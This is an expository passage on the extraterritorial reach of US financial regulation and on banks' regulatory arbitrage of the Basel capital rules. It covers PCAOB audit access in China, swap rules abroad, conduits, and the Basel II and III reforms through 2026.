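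The Act set a condition for market access and imposed no duty on any foreign government. It gave banks that wanted a New York branch a reason to press their own governments for better supervision. The Basel Committee followed in July 1992 with minimum standards for international banks. Each bank should have a capable home supervisor who oversees the whole group. The home and host supervisors should both agree before the bank opens an office abroad, and the home supervisor should be able to collect information from foreign offices. A host that finds any of this missing may restrict the bank or keep it out. Other supervisors needed less persuading than they had over money laundering, because BCCI had cheated depositors in their countries too.

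In 1996 Congress allowed the Federal Reserve to approve a foreign bank whose home supervisors were still working towards consolidated supervision. Under this easier test, the Federal Reserve approved New York branches for China Merchants Bank in 2007 and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) in 2008, after China had set up a separate banking regulator in 2003. In 2012 it found that ICBC met the full standard and let the bank buy control of a small American one. The Federal Reserve relies heavily on what the bank and its home supervisor tell it, so an approval is better evidence about a country's rules and procedures than about how firmly its officials apply them.

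### China and the inspection of auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, applied American law to accountants outside the United States. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are. A Senate committee had reasoned that leaving out foreign firms would open a large loophole. Inspectors read the audit working papers, which record what the auditors checked and found, so they can tell whether a clean opinion had any basis.

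European governments at first objected to American officials inspecting audit firms in their countries. Over the following years most European countries created their own audit regulators, a step the collapse of the Italian food company Parmalat had also encouraged. Many agreed to joint inspections with the PCAOB, which by 2022 was inspecting firms in more than fifty jurisdictions.

China refused for more than a decade. It cited national security and confidentiality, according to the Borneo Bulletin's *Chinese firms delisting risk eases with US audit data access*. Paul Hastings' *SEC Commissioner Paul Atkins promises increased enforcement of US listed Chinese companies* explains that Article 177 of China's securities law, which took effect in March 2020, bars Chinese companies from giving financial information to American regulators without the Chinese regulator's permission. An auditor in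 Shanghai thus had to break either Chinese law or American law.

The SEC's existing powers did little to help it get audit papers from China. In 2012 it brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding working papers, and in 2014 a judge ordered a six-month ban. The ban would have left many Chinese companies listed in New York without an auditor, and the following year the SEC settled with four of the firms for $500,000 each. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December.

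The new law moved the penalty from the auditors to the companies they audit. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a government was preventing full inspections of audit firms, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that had used those firms throughout. This put around 200 Chinese companies at risk. The PCAOB made its first such finding in 2021.

On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out the agreement's three main terms. The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep what they need, and they can interview anyone who worked on the audits. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

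More than thirty PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, including audits of large state-owned companies that China had kept closed to them. In December the PCAOB (2022) declared that it had complete access and withdrew its earlier findings. Its chair said the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an incentive to credit Congress, but the timing supports her, since China gave way twenty months after the law passed. Later that month Congress shortened the period from three years to two.

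The PCAOB has kept inspecting since. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a September 2025 speech, a PCAOB board member said inspectors had made critical findings at every Chinese and Hong Kong audit firm they had examined. About seventy companies based in mainland China had gone public in the United States so far that year, most of them with auditors outside China, and the board planned to look at those auditors closely. The PCAOB oversees these auditors too, but they may know less about a company's operations in China, and inspectors can review only the work the auditors did.

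American politicians still disagree about whether the 2022 agreement works. A letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott supports further action by Congress to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges altogether. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that Chinese auditors would be one of the main issues for the PCAOB's new members (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). The new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). That October the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the agency to visit mainland China. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor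 visits China for inspections*, 2026). The agreement remains in force, and the PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether to make a new finding against any country.

### Swaps traded abroad

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on, for example, an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. In 2008 the American insurer AIG nearly failed, largely because of swaps sold by a unit that ran much of its business from London. The US government committed about $182 billion to rescue it. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 therefore regulated swaps, giving the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over most of them. Dealers had to register, report their trades, and put standard swaps through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both. They also had to trade many of these swaps on regulated platforms.

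The Act applied these rules to swaps abroad if they had "a direct and significant connection" with American commerce. The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, read this broadly. He often cited AIG and the more than $6 billion that JPMorgan's London office lost in 2012, arguing that American taxpayers could end up paying for trades made anywhere.

Foreign governments disputed whose rules and inspectors would apply to their banks, but not the aim. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, had promised to have standard swaps cleared by the end of 2012. In April 2013 officials from Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the European Commission and several other governments warned the US Treasury secretary that overlapping rules would split the market.

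The CFTC compromised in July 2013. Foreign dealers that did enough business with Americans still had to register with it, but they could meet many of the requirements by following their home rules if the CFTC judged those rules comparable, an arrangement called substituted compliance. That December the CFTC accepted many of the rules of Australia, Canada, the European Union, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. Deutsche Bank, for example, could register as a swap dealer in the United States and manage its risks under European rules. This gave governments a reason to write rules like the American ones, because a favourable judgement spared their banks from complying with two sets of rules.

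The treatment of American banks' foreign affiliates depended on a detail. The table shows how the 2013 guidance applied the clearing and trading rules to a French dealer in London when it made swaps with each of three partners.

| The French dealer's partner | American clearing and trading rules |
|---|---|
| A pension fund in the United States | Apply |
| An American bank's London affiliate, with a guarantee from its parent | Apply, unless the CFTC accepts comparable foreign rules |
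| The same affiliate without the guarantee | Do not apply |

Large American banks responded by removing the guarantees. Their London affiliates made the same swaps as before, often with the same dealers, but the parent in New York no longer promised to pay if the affiliate could not. European clearing requirements did not start until 2016, so for about three years a swap between two London dealers could go uncleared.

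A customer who gives up a parent bank's guarantee has a weaker legal claim. In a crisis, though, the parent would be under great pressure to pay anyway, because other customers would stop trading with a bank that had let its London dealer fail. Removing the guarantees was a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, since the banks escaped the rule while most of the danger to the parent remained.

The CFTC only partly closed the gap. Its 2016 rule on collateral for swaps that do not go through a clearing house covers foreign subsidiaries whose accounts are consolidated with an American parent's, with or without a guarantee. In 2020 it adopted a broader rule on its other requirements that also covered some foreign subsidiaries without a guarantee. But this rule left out subsidiaries of banking groups supervised by the Federal Reserve, including the banks that had removed the guarantees. By then other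 large financial centres had their own swap rules, and the CFTC's majority preferred to rely on those rules and on the Federal Reserve.

### Courts, blocking laws and retaliation

American courts have also restricted how far American law reaches. National Australia Bank owned HomeSide, a Florida company that collected mortgage payments. In 2001 the bank wrote off more than $2 billion because HomeSide had overestimated its future income. Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued for fraud in New York. Lower courts had allowed such suits if enough of the misconduct or its effects occurred in the United States.

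The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* in June 2010. It held that an American statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so. The main ban on securities fraud therefore covers only securities listed on American exchanges and other securities bought or sold in the United States. The governments of Australia, Britain and France, which wanted their own courts and regulators to decide what shareholders could claim, had urged the Court to rule against the investors.

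Congress responded within a month in the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave the courts authority over foreign frauds in cases brought by the SEC or the Justice Department, if there was significant conduct in the United States or a foreseeable, substantial effect there. The Act did not restore private investors' suits, so the ruling ended that kind of extraterritorial reach. But Congress could still apply US law abroad by saying so clearly in a statute, as it did for swaps in the same Act.

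Other governments have passed blocking laws, which forbid their citizens and companies to obey certain foreign laws or orders. A French statute of 1968, strengthened in 1980, makes it a crime to supply business documents for foreign court cases except through official channels. In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that American judges could order the documents anyway, and French prosecutors have rarely enforced the statute. In 1996 the European Union forbade European companies to comply with American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It extended the ban in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The French oil company Total still pulled out of its Iranian gas project that August, because losing American banks and investors would have cost it far more than a penalty in Europe.

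China's Article 177 was more effective than the European laws because Chinese auditors had more to fear from the Chinese government than from the US government. It worked until the United States threatened to cut off Chinese companies' access to American investors, which the Chinese government itself wanted to keep.

Retaliation has had more effect than blocking laws when used by a jurisdiction that also controls a large market. During the dispute over swaps, the European Union delayed recognising American clearing houses. Without recognition, European banks that used them would have faced much higher capital requirements and might have taken their business elsewhere. In a February 2016 settlement, the CFTC agreed to let European clearing houses meet many of its requirements by following European rules.

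The Federal Reserve prompted a similar exchange in 2014, when it required large foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under a single holding company with its own capital. The European commissioner for finance had warned that Europe might respond in kind. In 2019 the European Union adopted a comparable requirement for large foreign banking groups, and the biggest American banks had to reorganise their European subsidiaries.

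## 1988 to 2008: how banks got around the capital rules

American banks removed the guarantees on their London affiliates' swaps using a method that banks had applied to the Basel capital rules since the 1990s. This kind of regulatory arbitrage keeps the business in the same place but restructures it to fit a category with a lower requirement. Banks can also move business to a country with lighter rules. A common international rule reduces the incentive to move, but it does not prevent restructuring. It may even make restructuring more profitable, because a method that works under the common rule works in every country that has adopted it.

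### One weight for every company

The 1988 Accord gave every company loan a weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 of capital to lend $100, however safe the borrower was. Large banks also made their own estimates of how much capital each loan needed. Suppose a bank estimates that it needs $2 for a $100 loan to a sound manufacturer and $12 for a $100 loan to a weak one. If it makes both loans, it must hold $16, which is more than the $14 it thinks it needs. If it then sells the sound loan, it must hold only $8, although it thinks it needs $12. It can pay the other $8 to its shareholders and still report the same capital ratio.

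Banks sold loans mainly through securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling investors claims on the repayments. Jackson and colleagues found that by March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of securitised loans outstanding, excluding mortgages. On average, that was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also securitise to raise cash, so capital rules explain only part of this. But Jackson and colleagues concluded that for some banks the capital ratio was starting to lose its meaning.

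The Accord had worked better in its early years. The average capital ratio of large banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, and several studies found that weakly capitalised banks rebuilt their capital faster where supervisors applied a firm minimum. Part of the rise may have come from pressure from investors, who could now compare banks. The benefit faded as banks learned to exploit the Accord's crude risk categories.

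The categories also affected lending to poorer countries. A loan to a Thai bank required capital equal to 8% of its value if it ran for more than a year, but only 1.6% if it ran for a year or less. Rodríguez (2002), in *International Banking Regulation*, a critique published by the Cato Institute, argues that the lower requirement encouraged the short-term lending between banks that contributed to the Asian crisis of 1997. Lenders already prefer to keep loans to risky borrowers short so they can get out quickly, so the lower requirement probably reinforced this habit more than it created it.

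### How a conduit worked

Conduits were the largest case of restructuring. A conduit is a company that a bank sets up to hold loans and securities off the bank's balance sheet. It buys loans that typically run for three to five years, and pays for them by selling commercial paper (short-term debt, here usually due within 30 days) to money market funds and other cautious investors. When the paper falls due, the conduit sells new paper to repay the old. The bank promises the conduit a credit line in case nobody buys the new paper.

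American supervisors treated a bank's liquidity line as protection against a shortage of cash, not against bad loans, because the bank did not have to pay for assets already in default. But the banks wrote the definition of default, and they usually tied it to a fall in an asset's credit rating or a rise in late payments, both of which move slowly. Half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days, so investors who saw trouble coming could decline to renew and collect their money from the bank before any asset was formally in default. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez therefore treat the lines as insurance against nearly all losses in *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013).

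The table shows what a US bank needed for 100 of ordinary company loans.

| How the bank financed the loans | Capital before September 2004 | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On its own books | 8 | 8 |
| In a conduit, with a full guarantee against bad loans | 8 | 8 |
| In a conduit, with a credit line of more than a year | 4 | 4 |
| In a conduit, with a credit line of a year or less | 0 | 0.8 |

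The 0.8 comes from counting 10% of the line as a loan and taking 8% of that. The total was usually higher, because most conduits also had a guarantee covering 5 to 10% of their assets, and banks had to hold the full 8% against it. With a 10% guarantee, a bank after 2004 needed 0.8 for the guarantee and 0.72 for the rest of the line. That total of 1.52 was less than a fifth of the capital it would have needed to keep the same loans on its books.

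The 2004 change was meant to tighten the rules. The supervisors had concluded that banks faced losses on even the shortest lines, and proposed to count 20% of each line. According to the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), seven commenters thought 20% was too high, and one warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage to foreign ones. The supervisors settled on 10%, which they also thought was closer to the capital that banks set aside by their own calculations. They expected the rule to affect only about 18 banking organisations.

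More importantly, the supervisors used the same rule to let banks permanently leave their conduits' assets out of risk-weighted assets. The American accounting board had required many banks to bring their conduits back onto their balance sheets after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in off-balance-sheet companies, collapsed in 2001. Some in the industry saw the earlier proposal as a relief package, according to the Asset Securitization Report's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*.

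American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, and conduits that returned to the balance sheet counted towards it. But a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet if somebody else bore most of the losses that past default rates predicted. Those rates were so low that, by one estimate, selling outsiders notes worth 0.1% of a conduit's assets was enough. The bank still bore the risk of larger losses. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper in this way and left less than $1 billion on its balance sheet.

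### Evidence that capital rules were the motive

Banks could have set up conduits for other reasons, such as serving customers who wanted cheap finance. Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks did it to get around the capital rules, using data on nearly all conduits from 2001 to 2009.

Commercial banks, which had the strictest capital rules, sponsored about three quarters of the paper, and mostly used the credit lines that saved capital. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting board began its review, and started again in late 2004, after the supervisors had issued their rule. Paper backed by commercial banks' credit lines then rose from $500 billion to $900 billion by July 2007. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more of this paper. They did not sponsor more paper with full guarantees, which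 protected investors almost identically but saved no capital. This suggests that weak banks were trying to save capital, because if they had simply wanted the loans, they should have used both.

The profit on a conduit was also too small to cover the cost of the capital. Acharya and colleagues assume that shareholders want a return 5 percentage points a year higher than lenders do. On that assumption, holding capital equal to 8% of loans costs an extra 0.40% of the loans each year. The few banks that reported their income from conduits earned about 0.10%. Deutsche Bank earned €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion. Under a full capital requirement, a bank with that income would have lost about 0.30% a year, so conduits were profitable only because the rules required less capital.

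Spain and Portugal required the same capital for a loan in a conduit as for one on the books, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. This alarmed investors in commercial paper, and within a day the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. The amount of paper outstanding in the American market fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

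Acharya and colleagues took every conduit that the rating agency Moody's covered and tracked until the end of 2008 whether investors who stopped renewing were repaid. No conduit with a credit line or a full guarantee defaulted. The only defaults were at conduits whose banks had promised less, and they affected 2.5% of all the paper outstanding in July 2007.

| Assumed loss on conduits' assets | Loss to sponsors | Loss to investors |
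|---|---|---|
| 5% | $68 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | $204 billion | $5.2 billion |

The loss rates are assumptions, since most banks published no figures. State Street, an American bank that did, lost about 23% before tax. The evidence for how the losses were divided is stronger, because it depends on which investors got their money back. At either rate, the sponsors bore more than 97%. A bank that had set aside 0.8 for loans in a conduit and then lost 5 on them had to cover the other 4.2 with capital it was already using elsewhere.

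In the three days around 9 August, the share price of a bank whose conduits equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank with none. Citigroup's conduits roughly equalled its equity, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro held more than twice its core capital. IKB, a mid-sized German lender whose conduit had put $16.7 billion mostly into repackaged American debt, needed a rescue led by a German state bank before the August panic.

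### Business that moved to lighter rules

Banks could not easily avoid the Accord by moving business abroad, because it applied to a bank's whole group. A French bank that lent from a branch in Panama had to count the loan in its capital ratio in Paris. But a separately incorporated subsidiary also had a local supervisor, who decided what it could do, how much capital it needed locally and when it had to write off a bad loan.

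*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tested whether banks shifted lending to countries with looser rules, using data on lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. It measured the yearly growth in the claims of each country's banks on each other country, including lending by local branches and subsidiaries. Three worldwide surveys of supervisors provided the data on how strict each country's rules were. The analysis covered about 14,000 yearly changes and controlled for income, distance, a shared language, legal protection for lenders and any permanent characteristics of either country.

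Banks' claims abroad grew by 2.9% a year on average. If a country's capital rules were stricter by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries), its banks' claims abroad grew 1.05 percentage points faster. If the receiving country's rules were stricter by the same amount, claims on it grew 0.77 points more slowly. Limits on banks' other activities, stronger supervisors and tougher audits had similar effects. Over ten years, stricter capital rules at home would raise total growth in claims from about a third to nearly a half.

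The study also found that, among 301 large banks, those from strict countries were more likely to have a subsidiary in a lax country. This supports the arbitrage explanation, because local rules matter more for subsidiaries than for other forms of foreign operation.

Governments might also change their rules in response to bank lending, which would reverse cause and effect. To address this, Houston and colleagues predicted each country's rules from features such as latitude, ethnic diversity and years of independence, and got the same result. This is only modest reassurance, because those features are also related to many other things that attract or repel banks. The surveys also rely on supervisors' own descriptions of their rules, so they would not reveal mock compliance.

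Lax rules attracted much more money when the country was also rich, protected property and creditors, and let lenders share information about borrowers. Creditor rights that were one standard deviation stronger went with 6 percentage points more growth in incoming claims, several times the effect of any rule. A poor country with weak courts therefore gained little by loosening its rules.

Other evidence suggests that strict rules at home need not push risk abroad. Spanish and Portuguese banks could not avoid their supervisors' rules on conduits by setting one up in another country, because the rules applied wherever the conduit was. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied 916 takeovers of banks by foreign buyers from 1995 to 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than their targets, which fits Houston and colleagues'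 findings. But the combined value of the two banks' shares tended to rise when a takeover was announced, and rose more when the buyer's home rules were stricter. Karolyi and Taboada read this as a mostly harmless form of arbitrage, in which a well-supervised bank takes over a less well-supervised one. Share prices cannot confirm that reading, because shareholders also gain when a bank takes risks that taxpayers will cover.

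Whether a rule encourages banks to move business abroad also depends on its type. In a presentation on international banking since the financial crisis, Ichiue distinguishes general rules from rules aimed at a bank's foreign business. A general rule may make lending at home less attractive than lending abroad, while a rule on foreign business raises the cost of doing business abroad.

### Basel II and banks' own models

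The Basel Committee responded to restructuring by tying the capital requirement more closely to risk. It published its first proposal in 1999 and the final text, Basel II, in 2004. The simpler method based risk weights on credit ratings from rating agencies. The more advanced methods let a bank, with its supervisor's permission, estimate the risk of each loan itself. Basel II also asked supervisors to review each bank's own assessment of its capital, and asked banks to publish more about their risks.

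Under the advanced methods, a bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year and, in the most advanced version, how much of the loan it would then lose. A formula turns these estimates into a capital requirement that should cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. The table shows the results for a two-and-a-half-year loan of 100 to a large company, assuming the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default.

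| Estimated chance of default within a year | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 7.4 |
| 2% | 9.2 |
| 5% | 12.0 |

(These figures leave out a general 6% increase that the Committee added later.) Under the 1988 Accord, all of these loans required 8% capital. The new scale removed banks' reason to sell sound loans and keep weak ones, as intended, but it gave them a reason to underestimate the risk of default. A bank that puts a borrower's chance of default at 0.5% instead of 1% needs about a quarter less capital, and a supervisor would need many years of default data to prove the estimate wrong.

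Large banks wanted this system because they had already built models to manage their own risks, which the Committee had let them use for market risk since 1996. They also expected lower requirements on their best loans, while smaller rivals would stay on the simpler method. Blom describes how they lobbied through the Institute of International Finance, a trade association of big banks, and how people who doubted the models were reluctant to object. Other writers Blom reviews give the Committee more credit, describing the talks as a dialogue through which supervisors learned how banks measured risk. The Committee also added a charge for losses from fraud, error and failed systems, despite fierce opposition from the banks. Ward (2002), in *The Supervisory Approach*, sees the proposals as part of a wider return from fixed rules to judgement, because the world is complex and rules go out of date.

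In trials in 2004 and 2005, 26 American banks applied the formula to their own books. It would have cut their total required capital by 15.5%, and at half of the banks the cut would have been about a quarter or more.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, received permission to use its own risk models in June 2007. Its risk weight for home mortgages fell from 50% to 15%, so £100 of mortgages needed £1.20 of capital instead of £4. In July it raised its interim dividend by 30%, explaining that it had capital to spare. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Northern Rock ran out of funding before it had large losses on its mortgages, so the case does not prove that its risk estimates were wrong. But it shows how quickly a bank could pay out capital when its measured risk fell, even if its loans had not changed.

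Banks' measured risk had been falling for years before Basel II took effect. Acharya and colleagues found that total assets at large American and European banks were 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 and 2.2 times in 2006. A bank that kept its capital ratio at exactly 8% would therefore have reduced its capital from 4.4% of total assets to 3.6%. Many of the banks had moved into highly rated securities and off-balance-sheet business that did badly in 2007 and 2008, rather than into safer assets that would have made the change harmless. According to research that Acharya and colleagues cite, the leverage ratio predicted banks' share returns in that crisis better than the risk-weighted ratio did.

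Basel II cannot be the main cause of the crisis, since American banks were still under the 1988 rules in 2007 and many European banks had only begun to change. It made conduits less advantageous, because its simpler method counted 20% of a short-term credit line when setting capital, where European rules had counted nothing. But it also cut the risk weight on top-rated securities, so banks needed capital of only 1.6% of the securities' value to hold them on their own books and had less reason to hide them.

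### Whether countries raced to the bottom

Most countries in the surveys tightened their limits on what banks could do between 1999 and 2006, despite critics' concern about a race to the bottom. If banks send money to countries with lighter rules, each government has a reason to loosen its own, and the others have a reason to follow. Houston and colleagues present their results as support for this concern. Vietnam, Nicaragua, the Dominican Republic and Costa Rica tightened their limits a great deal, while Mexico, Belgium, Oman and Romania were among the few that loosened them. Around 100 countries had already adopted the Accord's capital minimum by 1999.

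Part of the explanation is that loosening the rules attracted little business, and most of it went to rich countries with good courts. A government that visibly fell below the Basel minimum also made its banks look unsafe to foreign lenders. For most countries, meeting the Basel ratio on paper was worth more than the business that openly lax rules would have brought.

Some economists welcome competition between regulators. Kane (1999) argues in *How Offshore Financial Competition Disciplines Exit Resistance by Incentive-Conflicted Bank Regulators* that officials often protect failing banks and hide the cost from taxpayers. When depositors can move their money to better-run foreign banks, the cover-up becomes too expensive to continue. In this account, money leaves a country because its supervision is bad, and the threat of money leaving improves supervision. Rodríguez concludes that countries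 should drop the Basel approach, let national systems compete, and at most use a leverage ratio with no risk weights.

Kane's argument fits countries whose deposit guarantees have lost credibility, but the conduits developed in countries where investors fully trusted the banks' promises and had no reason to ask what backed them. The banks' share returns suggest that a leverage ratio is harder to escape than a risk-weighted one. But American banks already faced a leverage ratio, and they kept their conduits out of it by selling notes worth a thousandth of the conduits' assets.

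Competition weakened the details of the rules, though no government on the Committee lowered the 8% minimum. American supervisors halved their proposed charge on credit lines after banks complained about its cost and about foreign rivals. Most European supervisors kept ignoring conduits even after accounting standards put them back on banks' balance sheets. These decisions were too technical to attract much attention, so a country could make them without looking lax. By contrast, Spain and Portugal kept the full requirement, and their banks had no conduits to rescue in August 2007.

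## 2008 to 2026: Basel III and the United States' departures from its own standards

Citigroup reported capital ratios above the Basel minimum throughout 2008, the year the US government put $45 billion into it to keep it open. This was possible because most of the required 8% could be long-term debt and securities that mixed features of debt and shares. Only about 2 of those 8 percentage points had to be common equity, the ordinary shares and retained profits that absorb losses while a bank is still open.

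### What Basel III contains and who wanted it

The Basel Committee published Basel III in December 2010. Its main change was to the quality of capital, as the table shows for a bank with 100 of risk-weighted assets.

| Capital required | Before | Basel III minimum | With the new buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity | about 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| All core capital | 4 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 10.5 |

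A bank can use the buffer, but it must then keep some of its profits. If its common equity falls to 6%, for example, it must keep at least 60% of them rather than pay them out as dividends, share buybacks or bonuses. The largest banks must also meet a surcharge of 1 to 3.5%, depending on how much damage their failure would do worldwide.

Basel III added a leverage ratio, which requires core capital of at least 3% of all assets and other exposures. A bank with 400 of OECD government bonds needed no capital for them under the 1988 weights, but needs 12 under this rule. Basel III also added two liquidity rules. One requires enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and the other requires stable funding over a year. Under the 30-day rule, a bank that has promised a conduit a credit line of 100 must assume that the conduit will draw all of it. American supervisors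 had counted a tenth of such a line when setting capital requirements.

The United States, Britain and Switzerland wanted the highest capital ratios. Germany and France argued for lower ones and a long transition, because their banks had less common equity. They also disliked the leverage ratio, which the United States already used, because it constrained banks with many low-risk assets. Germany was the only member to withhold agreement in July 2010. The negotiators settled several disputes much as they had in 1988, by letting contested items count as capital up to a limit. French banks could count some of their stakes in insurers, Japanese banks some of their future tax savings, and American banks some of the value of their contracts to collect other lenders' mortgage payments.

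The G20 leaders backed the work politically, and in April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) out of an older Group of Seven forum, giving seats to the large emerging economies. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and bodies such as IOSCO and the Basel Committee. It publishes the list of banks subject to the surcharge. Its members promise to adopt the main standards and accept reviews, but the FSB, like the Basel Committee, has no legal power over them.

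The Committee finished Basel III in December 2017 with rules that limited how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. The most disputed rule was the output floor. If a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 50 and the standard method gives 100, the bank must report 72.5. The United States had wanted a floor of 75%, and France had opposed anything above 70%.

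### How members grade each other's rules

In 2012 the Committee began a peer review programme, which it had lacked in the 1990s. The programme tracks whether members adopt the rules on time, whether their texts match the Basel text, and whether banks applying the rules get consistent results, according to WatersTechnology's *Basel III Progress Report*. To check the texts, supervisors from other countries compare a member's regulations with the standard, estimate how much each gap changes banks' capital ratios, and assign one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. They grade about a dozen parts separately, then the whole.

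The reviews of December 2014 found the United States largely compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant. The EU had exempted banks' derivatives with companies, pension funds and governments from a capital charge for the risk that the other side's credit weakens. It also required less capital for loans to small firms. The main US shortfall was in the rules for securitised loans. Congress had banned regulators from using credit ratings, and the formula they used instead sometimes set lower capital requirements than the Basel one.

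These grades cover only the text of the rules for internationally active banks, not how firmly officials enforce it. The EU got no credit for applying its rules to thousands of banks, while the United States applied the full set to about a dozen. A bad grade carried no penalty beyond publicity, and the EU kept its derivatives exemption. But publicity worked on many other members. The trade-press article *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that the reviews identified 98 flaws, 32 of them material, and that members had dealt with most of them. Another, *Basel Committee names and shames regulatory laggards*, lists the United States with Mexico and China among the members that had missed deadlines for key rules.

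### American exceptions before 2023

The United States had adopted Basel II late and only in part. It finished its version at the end of 2007 and required it only of banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures. In September 2009, in Pittsburgh, the G20 leaders promised that all their major financial centres would adopt Basel II by 2011. The first American banks began using it for their official capital ratios in 2014, ten years after the Basel Committee published it.

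Some US departures made the rules stricter. In 2010 Congress passed the Collins Amendment, which prevents large banks from using their own models to lower their capital requirements below the level set by the ordinary rules. The United States also set a tougher surcharge for its largest banks than the Basel Committee did. Since the crisis, the Federal Reserve has run a yearly stress test, which has no equivalent in Basel III. The test estimates each large bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, and the Federal Reserve uses the result to set an extra capital requirement.

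US regulators applied weaker rules to banks below the largest. After Congress relaxed the law in 2018, the agencies exempted most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets from the 30-day liquidity rule, and let banks with up to $700 billion leave unrealised losses on many of their bonds out of their capital. Silicon Valley Bank, with $209 billion in assets, benefited from both changes. It failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. Meeting the requirement might not have saved it from so fast a run, but its managers would have had to deal with the shortage sooner. The exemptions arguably broke no US commitment, since the Basel Committee writes its rules for internationally active banks.

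### The fight over the "endgame"

On 27 July 2023 the three agencies proposed to apply the last part of Basel III, which American bankers call the "endgame", to every bank with $100 billion or more in assets. The proposal would have raised the affected holding companies' common equity requirements by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Federal Reserve governors Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller voted against it.

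Opponents had a substantive argument that American banks would have had to hold capital twice against the same risks, unlike most of their foreign rivals. The new rules added a capital charge for losses from fraud, error and failed systems and raised the charge for trading, while the stress test already made large banks hold capital against both. Supporters answered that the 2008 crisis had shown both charges to be too low, and that the regional bank failures had just shown the danger of thin capital.

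The banks took their case to the public through the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, which ran television advertisements saying that loans would become more expensive. The industry also prepared to sue. Pension funds, housing groups and renewable energy investors objected to particular charges. Blundell, a lawyer, calls the opposition "loud, public and visceral" in *Splintering of the international capital framework*. In March 2024 Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, told Congress to expect "broad and material changes".

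Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version in September 2024, but the agencies never issued it. Barr gave up the supervision post early in 2025 but stayed on as a governor. Bowman, who had opposed the original plan, took the post and wrote the replacement.

The agencies started with the leverage ratio. The largest American bank holding companies had needed 5%, which was 2 points above the Basel minimum of 3%. A November 2025 rule, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025), replaced those 2 points with half of the company's surcharge under the international method. A company with a 2% surcharge now needs 4%. Basel uses the same formula, so the rule lowered the US requirement to the international standard but not below it.

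On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a new version of the endgame, along with cuts to the surcharge and to smaller banks' requirements. The table compares it with the earlier plans, though the estimates cover slightly different groups of banks.

| Plan | Change in required common equity | Banks covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | +16% | Holding companies affected by the proposal |
| September 2024 outline | +9% | The eight largest and most complex |
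| March 2026 proposals | −2.4% | The largest banks |
| The same, with stress test changes | −4.8% | The largest banks |

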